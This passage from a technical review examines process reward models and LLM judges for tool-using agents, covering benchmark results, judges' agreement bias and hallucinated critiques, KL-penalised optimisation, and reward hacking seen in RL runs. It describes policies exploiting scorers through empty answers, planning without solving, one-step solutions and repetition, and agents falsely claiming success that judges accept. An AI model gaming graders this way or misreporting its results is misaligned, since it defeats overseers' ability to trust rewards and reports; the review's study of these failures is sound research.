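Adding step labels to the outcome verdict improved results with all five judges. The gains were clearest for the two Qwen models and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, whose score rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 77.4%.

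With the three strongest judges, however, choosing attempts by step labels alone worked worse than choosing by the outcome verdict alone, especially when the judge counted +1 steps, which favors long attempts. The two-stage method did worse than the majority vote with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and only tied it with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. The sample also looks small. All the percentages fit a set of 53 questions, in which case the rise from 56.6% to 64.2% would be four questions and Gemini's gain would be one.

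The rule about dependent steps also mattered. When Fan and colleagues had the judges assess each step independently, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning dropped from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning improved from 49.1% to 52.8%. Spreading an error to later steps seems to help only if the judge can tell where the error started.

Using a judge to choose among eight finished attempts is also less demanding than using it to train the agent, because the agent can't learn which attempts the judge overrates.

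### Reward models outside their own domain

In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models from other fields transfer to tool use. Each of their 984 test cases gives the history of a task and two possible next actions, one right and one wrong, so guessing scores 50%. For some cases, they took a correct reference trajectory and had a model propose a different action at one step. For others, they let a model run the whole task and, if it failed, had an LLM find the first wrong step and write a correction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on whether the action labelled right was better. In a sample of 100 verified cases, humans agreed with the result 96% of the time.

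Li and colleagues compared 17 models on four sets of tasks. These are the scores of ten of them, in percent:

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Llemma-7b-prm (mathematics) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
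| Math-Shepherd (mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| WebShepherd-8B (web navigation) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

All four PRMs built for mathematics or web navigation averaged below 55%, which is close to chance, but some of their individual scores were not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose the right action in only 29.7% of the 118 GTA cases. That is too low to be chance, so the model must have been responding systematically to something that tends to accompany the wrong action. When Li and colleagues used various models to pick among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, those that scored below 50% on the benchmark often made the agent's results worse.

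Li and colleagues trained the three ToolPRM models, all versions of Qwen3-4B, on 542 cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Base learned to name the better action, and CoT also learned to reproduce reasoning written by GPT-5-mini. GRPO was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each right choice. All three improved greatly on new cases from the same two task sets.

The results were different on GTA and ToolTalk, which weren't used in training. The untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9%. Base fell to 51.6% and CoT to 56.0%, relative losses of 20.4% and 13.6%, while GRPO rose to 79.0%, a relative gain of 21.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that supervised training led the models to rely on patterns specific to the training tasks and that reinforcement learning made them more robust. Their evidence comes from one small base model and 204 test cases.

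GRPO's lead over the commercial models also depends on BFCL, one of its training sets. Without BFCL, it averages 76.0%, compared with 84% to 85% for GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those three scored only 41% to 46% on BFCL, even though GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped to verify the cases, so the BFCL results should be treated with some caution. One published case, which suggests a cause of the low scores, involves a user who wants files copied to another folder. The copy tool works only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A judge that goes by the user's intention would prefer the direct copy, which breaks the tool's rules.

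A method that works well in mathematics may gain little in tool use. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge whole solutions correctly and found that their step labels improved as a by-product. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, but its first-error accuracy on *AgentProcessBench* rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two measures differ somewhat, but both depend on finding the first wrong step. The paper's theoretical analysis predicts weaker gains where step correctness only loosely determines the outcome. Customer service fits this description reasonably well, because a wrong step can still end in the right database state.

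AgentPRM's retraining in every round addresses a related problem. A changing policy forces the reward model to extrapolate, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

### Position, length and self-preference

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that LLM judges comparing finished answers favor longer answers and answers in certain positions, regardless of quality, and that some favor particular model families. There is much less evidence about judges that score agent steps.

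Pisupati and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing how often a judge flagged steps by an agent from its own model family and steps by an agent from another family. They found no significant self-preference in any judge, but the test could have missed a moderate effect because it covered only two families and didn't hold the number of real errors constant. They also found a small difference in step length between the two agents, which they judged unlikely to matter. This rules out length as an explanation for their other results, but it doesn't show whether judges prefer longer steps.

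The closest finding to a position effect comes from research on coding agents. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) varied how much information the judge received. It concludes that many current evaluators measure a step's apparent relevance, or evidence from late in the trajectory, rather than how much the step contributed to the result. A judge that relies on late evidence might give too much credit to whatever the agent did just before the task ended.

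Long records can also reduce accuracy without favoring either side. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the decisive screenshot from a computer-use task along with a growing number of other screenshots from the same trajectory. The verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots. Adding the same amount of image noise didn't have this effect, so the cause seems to be competing content rather than length.

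### Newer judges

Most tests of judges newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash cover verdicts on whole trajectories rather than single steps. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 judges of computer-use tasks, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and has them return only success or failure. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and failed trajectories. It scored 80.9% when it could inspect the trajectory with tools and 68.6% when it judged directly. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, dropping from 77.6% to 70.4%.

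Fan, Cong and colleagues report step-level scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4 and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to diagnose failures in agents that process video, audio and images, after validating the model against human labels on 200 trajectories. No published test appears to give first-error accuracy for these newer models on customer-service or search tasks like those in *AgentProcessBench*.

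The most detailed step-level figures for a newer judge come from Wan and colleagues, who had humans label 5,634 steps of computer-use agents as correct or incorrect. About 500 were incorrect. Their judging system, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, found 43.0% of the incorrect steps, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were incorrect. A different judging system with GPT-5-mini found 30.6% of the incorrect steps. In the worked example's terms, the DeepSeek system passes about 96% of correct steps and 57% of incorrect ones, a reward gap of 0.39. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept tasks whose outcomes are unclear from the screenshots, so the gap would probably be wider on ordinary tasks.

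## When the reward model accepts or invents false claims

Accuracy figures don't explain a judge's errors, some of which are hallucinations. In the refund example, a judge might accept the customer's false claim about the fare or report a fare check that never took place. Either error raises the score of a bad attempt.

An invented fault can lower the score of a correct attempt. In attempt A, the agent checks the fare and correctly declines the refund. Suppose the judge wrongly marks the agent down for not looking up the booking, although it did, and this cuts A's average step score from 0.6 to 0.3. If the other three attempts keep their scores, A's GRPO advantage falls from 0 to −0.90, and the update makes the correct refusal less likely.

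### Judges that accept the agent's account

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on web-browsing agents. Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in business software. Six experts reviewed the resulting 1,302 trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress. On a subset that two experts labeled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

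The table gives results for five of the twelve judges and for the original benchmarks' scripts. Precision is the share of trajectories marked successful that did succeed, and recall is the share of successful trajectories that the judge found.

| Judge | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 86.1 |
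| NNetNav (an earlier judge design, running on Llama 3.3) | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| Benchmark scripts | 83.8 | 55.9 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each one passed were failures. The scripts passed fewer failures but missed 44% of the successes, often because of trivial differences in wording. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

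Lù and colleagues examined a GPT-4o judge's mistakes. In one case, a user asked an agent to filter a list by a unique ID. The agent tried several times and failed, then stated in its reasoning that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this claim in its own reasoning and marked the trajectory successful. In another case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. Lù and colleagues conclude that judges easily agree with the agent's reasoning even when it is wrong. They don't count how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the 30% it explains.

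### Why false claims get through

Most reward models can't open an airline's database or repeat a tool call, so they can't check whether a customer is wrong about a fare.

Giving the judge more information doesn't necessarily help much. Lù and colleagues varied what their GPT-4o mini judge received about the final web page. Its precision was 60.7% with no view of the page, 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with a structured text version and 62.1% with both. Even with the screenshot, more than a third of the trajectories it judged successful were failures.

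One likely reason reward models accept false claims is that they read the agent's reasoning in the same transcript as the tool results, where a confident sentence such as "the filter is now active" looks much like a report of something that happened. An agent can therefore supply evidence in its own favor, whether or not it has been trained to do so.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call the general tendency to approve flawed behavior "agreement bias". They tested models that process both images and text, from more than 13 families, on roughly 1,300 tasks in web browsing, desktop computer use and robotics. Scripts with access to the environment's state supplied the reference verdicts. The team first corrected faulty scripts, and the revised ones agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of trajectories.

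In the worst cases, judges detected only 50% of failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs, including some meant to reduce bias. It was worse when the judge had to choose between success and failure than when it could use a finer scale, and it grew as the agent became more capable relative to the judge. Majority voting did little to correct it.

A judge with this weakness does the most damage when the agent often fails, as it does early in training. If the judge recognizes 90% of successes and 50% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge would pass 18 successes and 40 failures, so most of the attempts it rewards would be failures.

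The judges seemed to have the relevant knowledge. Andrade and colleagues had a model describe good behavior on a task before it saw the agent's actions, using only the instructions and the starting screen. The model then judged the trajectory using that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. A model asked in advance how to handle a refund would probably write that the agent should check the fare conditions, but the same model may overlook the missing check when it reads a fluent transcript that ends in success. The description also works as a rubric, though, so the gain doesn't prove that the agent's account caused the original errors.

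Shared false beliefs are another possible cause. If the judge and the agent were trained on similar text, both may contain the same false belief, such as that airlines refund most tickets, and neither will check it. But the bias doesn't depend on this, because Andrade and colleagues also found it when the agent and the judge were different models. On one set of tasks in the *AgentRewardBench* data, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 7.7 points and the Qwen2.5-VL agent's by 19.3.

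A written justification is a weak safeguard against these errors. Some judges give the verdict before the explanation, and even when the explanation comes first, the model may already favor a verdict and write reasons that fit. Andrade and colleagues show a judge that approves a flawed trajectory and rationalizes its mistake. A plausible rationalization can be worse than no explanation for a developer who reads the critiques to audit the scores.

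### False assumptions inserted into mathematics

Studies of agent trajectories can't easily show what caused a score, because a successful trajectory differs from a failed one in many ways. In mathematics, researchers can change one thing in a solution and score it again. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench and scored them with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Some changes kept the meaning and should have left the score unchanged, while others made the solution wrong or unsupported and should have lowered it. In one published example of a hallucinated step, the solution suddenly assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20.

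| Change | Average change in score, Qwen | Average change in score, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen model penalized the false assumptions heavily on average, lowering its scores by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many scores fell by the full point, but a substantial number barely moved. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, that average would mean that 22% of the false assumptions received no penalty.

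Skywork's much smaller drop doesn't necessarily show that it accepted the assumptions as true. The Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, and a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one bad step can lower the whole score. Skywork estimates the chance of success, and a solution gets the score of its last step. An unsupported assumption that the rest of the solution never uses may leave the answer correct, in which case a good estimate of success need not fall much.

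The results for mismatched questions are hard to interpret because the paper's description of them conflicts with its summary statistics. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized a solution paired with the wrong question, with the distribution of drops peaking at about 0.8, and that the Qwen model largely missed the mismatch. But the summary statistics, reproduced in the table, put the average drop at only 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen. They also write in a figure caption that the Qwen model misses hallucinations, which doesn't fit an average drop of 0.78. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the mismatched questions are poor evidence about either model, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.15 needs replication.

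Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. The Qwen model's scores count against the strongest version of this claim, because they changed sharply when numbers in the solutions were altered, even though the text was just as fluent. But the altered numbers contradict something the PRM can read, whereas the airline agent's false claim contradicts only a fare rule that no tool has fetched. Removing the question barely affected the Qwen model's scores, which suggests that the model relies heavily on whether a solution is consistent with itself, as the refund transcript is.

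### Invented checks and invented faults

Lù and colleagues describe another mistake by the judge. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, told the user it had found it, and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, although the agent never claimed to have bought anything.

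Judges also report faults that aren't there. The GPT-4o mini judge, given the text version of the final page, had to say whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. Only 7.2% of its positive answers matched the experts' labels, though it found 70.8% of the real cases. If these figures cover all 1,106 trajectories in the test set, the judge reported side effects in about 700 of them, while the experts found 72. If it had flagged the same number at random, about 6.5% of its flags would have been correct. The word "could" in the question probably encouraged the judge to answer yes, and not every wrong answer involves an invented fact. But a developer who subtracted points for these reports would mostly penalize agents that had caused no side effects.

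Training usually rewards a judge only for the right grade, so the judge can earn full reward on a flawed attempt while citing faults that don't exist. Suppose it correctly grades the refund example 0 but says the agent looked up the wrong passenger. Because the grade matches the label, training reinforces the false explanation too. If the judge then learns to find a wrong passenger in every refund, it will grade correct refunds 0 as well. An agent given the wrong-passenger critique as feedback would fix the wrong thing and leave the fare unchecked.

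*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs, addresses this problem with what its developers call meta-verification. This is a second check, on the critique rather than the proof. Its purpose is to establish whether the faults that the critique names are real. One simple way to use such a check is to multiply two scores:

judge's reward = accuracy of the grade × validity of the critique

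A correct grade with an invented explanation would then receive little or no reward. The developers report that meta-verification largely reduced hallucinated issues. Accurate critiques mattered to them because they also train the model to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them, and an invented problem would lead it to "repair" a sound step.

This approach should work on some of an agent judge's errors. A second model can search the transcript and find that the agent never called the fare tool, or that the agent did look up the right passenger. Like the first judge, the second model can't see the fare conditions. If it shares the first judge's weaknesses, it may also accept a fault that the first judge invented.

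### Training on a hallucination detector's scores

An obvious remedy for false claims is to reward steps that contain none. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* with small reasoning models that answer questions about a given text. A hallucination detector called HHEM-2.1 compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with the text. When the final answer was correct, each supported sentence earned a reward of 1 and each unsupported sentence earned −1.

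Compared with human labels on 200 responses, the detector had 86% precision and 83% recall. If these figures refer to hallucinated sentences, about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was not a hallucination, and it missed about one in six hallucinated sentences.

During training, the models also learned to write sentences that were faithful to the text but added nothing, a problem that better detection wouldn't fix. In the refund example, "the customer is asking for a refund" and "the customer would like the money back" would both earn full marks. Nie and colleagues therefore compared each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the two meant nearly the same thing, the later sentence lost 0.2. The penalty grew by 0.2 with each further repetition of the same earlier sentence, so the fifth repetition earned nothing.

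Removing this penalty lowered one model's average answer faithfulness from 79.8% to 77.9% and its accuracy from 62.3 to 61.1. The drops were fairly small, perhaps because a separate penalty on repeated phrases stayed in place. Without the repetition penalty, the averages fell to 74.1% and 54.7.

In reasoning that led to correct answers, the method cut the same model's share of hallucinated sentences from 21.0% to 7.5%, according to a different LLM from the one that supplied the rewards. When Nie and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, the answers became more faithful to the text but the reasoning became less so.

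They trained each model a second time with a general language model, Qwen3-8B, in place of the detector. Of the experiments in these studies, this one comes closest to showing how a scorer's errors affect training. Each cell gives the percentage of faithful answers, followed by accuracy, measured as an F1 score against the reference answer.

| Model trained | Before training | Scored by Qwen3-8B | Scored by HHEM-2.1 |
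|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 76.4 / 60.5 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 76.1 / 62.1 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 83.4 / 67.4 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

With the detector's scores, all three models improved on both measures. With Qwen3-8B's scores, the weakest model still improved a lot, but Qwen3-1.7B did worse on both than it had before training. Nie and colleagues don't give Qwen3-8B's error rate against human labels, so it isn't clear whether it accepted more false sentences, rejected more true ones, or both.

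The detector in these experiments had the full source text, which contained the evidence for the answer. An airline agent's transcript may not contain the evidence needed to check a claim. It also includes the customer's message, so a detector that treats the whole transcript as its source would mark "the fare is refundable" as fully supported. To catch the error, it would have to use only tool results as evidence for facts about the booking. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the method works for tool use.

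In an experiment with images, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared external scores with self-judging, where the policy and the judge share all their false beliefs. *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* describes two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on scores from separate tools, including an object detector that helps test whether things mentioned in the reasoning appear in the image. The other rated its own reasoning from 0 to 1. Both versions received one overall reward for each response, not a score for each step.

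Self-judging raised the score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images, from 50.3 to 55.2, while the external tools raised it to 67.6. On V*Bench, which tests attention to visual detail, self-judging lowered the score from 78.5 to 77.8, and the tools raised it to 80.6. On HallBench, a test of hallucination, the self-judged model scored 46.1 and the tool-judged one 59.4. The sizes of the changes on HallBench are uncertain because the comparison uses a baseline of 48.3, but the paper's main results list that score for the 3-billion-parameter model and 56.0 for the 7-billion one.

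Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop in which a model that hallucinates a cat in the picture will also approve reasoning that mentions the cat. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the self-judge approved hallucinated objects. The external reward also combined five measures, including one for repetition and one for consistency between steps, so its advantage may not come only from checking the image independently.

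Andrade and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that better judgments improve agents' behavior. When their two-step judge supervised the agents, task completion rose by 9 percentage points for a web agent, 5 for a desktop agent and 8 for a robot controller. However, the judge gave feedback while the agents worked, and its scores weren't used as a reward for reinforcement learning.

None of these studies isolates how hallucinated scores affect the training of a tool-using agent. *AgentRewardBench* measures errors in verdicts on whole trajectories, and the studies that trained models on the scores used reading comprehension, images or mathematics. To isolate the effect, researchers could take a judge's step scores, correct only those that rest on a false claim, and train the same agent once on the original scores and once on the corrected ones.

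## How reinforcement learning exploits errors in step scores

Reinforcement learning makes overrated attempts more frequent, because training repeats whatever scored highest, and overrated attempts are more common near the top than elsewhere.

Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts contain a phrase that raises their score above that of every attempt without it. The highest-scoring of ten attempts then contains the phrase 18% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a hundred contains it 87% of the time. Training then makes the phrase more likely, so it appears in more than 2% of the next batch.

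### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which a score and the quality behind it come apart. The mildest is noise. If the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution, only part of any gain in score is real:

real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

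When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, an attempt that scores 2 points above average is actually 1 point better than average, on average. Like a judge's random errors, this kind of noise slows improvement but can't make quality fall.

Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes, which happens when the policy's outputs stop resembling the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that people found helpful. Similarly, if the agents in the airline's training data nearly always looked up the fare before confirming it, rewarding the confirmation would work until the policy began confirming fares without looking them up.

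### The penalty for drift

Developers usually try to keep the policy close to familiar data by charging it for moving away. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. It is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's own outputs. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

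The policy that maximizes this objective gives each output its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and the exploit scores 0.9 while every other output scores 0.4. With β = 0.5, the exploit's share of outputs rises only to 0.3%. With β = 0.1 it reaches 13%, and with β = 0.05 it reaches 96%.

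With a high β, the penalty would hold back a rare correct behavior as strongly as a rare harmful one, because the formula uses only the score and the old probability.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how far a policy can move before quality falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans, and its scores counted as true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences between pairs of answers, and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters trained on the smaller models' scores. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that

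true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Quality first rises and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps climbing. By this formula, the policy is back at its original quality once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

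The penalty acted like early stopping. At any distance from the reference policy, true quality was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend heavily on their training settings.

These experiments date from the GPT-3 era and gave each answer a single score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended them with newer models and asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. The attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

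√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further than about log M brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimization. More data extends this limit very slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, and the attainable gain by about 11%. Their labels contained at most random errors, so a reward model with a systematic bias would presumably reach its limit sooner.

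### How combining the scores decides the exploit

When every step has its own score, the policy can also exploit the rule that combines the scores. The table compares three hypothetical attempts. The first has three useful steps, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and reaches the right answer, which is worth 1 under rules that count the answer. The other two contain only empty steps, such as restating the plan. The reward model gives each of these steps 0.9 because it contains no errors.

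| Rule | Three real steps, right answer | Eight empty steps, wrong answer | One empty step, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steps, plus answer | 3.4 | **7.2** | 0.9 |
| Average step | 0.8 | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Product of steps | 0.50 | 0.43 | **0.90** |
| Lowest step | 0.7 | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Lowest step, plus answer | **1.7** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When step scores are summed, each extra empty step adds 0.9, so a long enough attempt can outweigh any fixed reward for the right answer. Using the lowest step score instead removes the incentive to pad, but each real step then risks lowering the attempt's score, so the best strategy is to do as little as possible. Adding the reward for a right answer to the lowest step score ranks these three attempts correctly. However, it has no effect on problems where every attempt fails, so the step scores alone determine what training reinforces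 on those problems.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs is crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They trained a PRM, which can give negative scores, on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train models on about 8,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In one training example, a model plans for three steps and then calculates for six, making mistakes along the way. The three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculating steps received negative credit, even the first, which the PRM had scored 0.90. Training on these credits teaches the model to plan and not to calculate.

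Their alternative finds the step with the lowest score, credits that score to it and every earlier step, and gives later steps 0. In practice they use a smooth approximation that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. In the same example, all nine steps then receive negative credit, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers already judge finished solutions by their lowest step score and that, unlike a sum, the minimum can't grow with the number of steps.

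A disadvantage of the rule for agents is that when an agent repairs its worst mistake, the repair gets a credit of 0 because it comes after the worst step.

### What happened under each rule

With the sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. These are the results for that model under the minimum rule:

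| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Right answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM, plus right answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The paper gives the PRM-only average as 49.3, but the five scores behind it average 48.3. The PRM alone therefore matched training on right answers, and it needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The combined reward's lead on this model comes almost entirely from AMC23, which appears to have 40 problems. On two other base models, the combined reward beat the next best reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

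Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so these averages leave out what happened later. With the PRM as the only reward, hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in all their PRM-only runs. They describe three kinds of exploit:

- **Planning without solving.** Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, the model wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never computed a number. This is the exploit that the sum encourages.
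- **Everything in one step.** The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, and one way of calculating the expected reward penalized solutions with more steps. The model stopped writing blank lines. In the published example, it works through a triangle problem in one long step and gets √545 instead of 30.
- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so it can't take into account that no solution follows. This was the most common exploit when the PRM was the only reward.

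In a run that combined a reward for right answers with doubled PRM rewards, the model began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and give such solutions a reward of 0, but the model switched to repeating itself in different words.

### Two PRMs as the only reward

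Tiwari and colleagues also used the two PRM families they had tested on altered solutions as the only reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math competition. Under a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

The low accuracy doesn't show that the PRM made the policy worse at mathematics, because Tiwari and colleagues report neither the untrained policy's accuracy nor a comparison run with a reward for right answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3% to 4% is about one problem, and a model of this size may be unable to solve many more under any reward. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a mathematics model of the same size solved 13.3% of the problems before training and 10.0% after training on right answers alone, a difference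 of one problem.

The reward is stronger evidence because this PRM estimates the chance of success. An average above 0.8 should therefore mean that most answers are right, however small the policy model is, but the estimate was about twenty times too high.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by rephrasing its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The PRM's average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. In their earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed a larger Skywork model's scores, which suggests that the policy had learned wording that this PRM scores too highly. They don't report rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions, which would have been the direct comparison. The other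 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning either. It could come from elaborate but wrong mathematics that survives rephrasing, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions similarly.

With the Qwen PRM, where a solution's reward is its lowest step score, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0% within 100 training steps. An accuracy of 0% is a clear failure even without a baseline for comparison. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it receives the maximum reward, like the single empty step in the table.

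In a different test, this PRM, the Qwen model, had looked safer than the small Skywork model. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimizer to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the strings raised the Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered the Qwen model's. One likely reason is that the flawed step stayed in the solution and kept the minimum step score low. Reinforcement learning could remove that step along with the rest of the solution.

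### Human labels and a model's own labels

The labels behind a PRM also affect which exploit appears. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without. The unsupervised method considers each possible position of the first error, marks the earlier steps "+" and that step "−", and measures the probability the base model assigns to those marks. It scores several solutions together, so each provides context for the next. The PRM then learns to choose the positions whose marks are most probable.

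The team used both PRMs as rewards with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule, in runs of 532 iterations. With the PRM as the only reward, the results were:

| Policy | PRM with human labels | PRM without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Empty answers within 50 iterations | No sign of hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty answers after several hundred iterations | No sign of hacking |
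| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty answers from about iteration 30 | One unfinished step from about iteration 100 |

In the last case, the policy learned to begin a correct solution and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two equations without solving them and received a score of 0.99. This response is more sensible than an empty one, but it still doesn't answer the question.

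To find the cause, the team trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step rather than returning to empty answers. The team concludes that the pattern of labels matters more than the training method, although it tested this on only one policy and hasn't established what in the labels makes the difference. In the published example, the single-step solution reaches the right answer, so the exploit defeats step-by-step scoring without necessarily harming the result.

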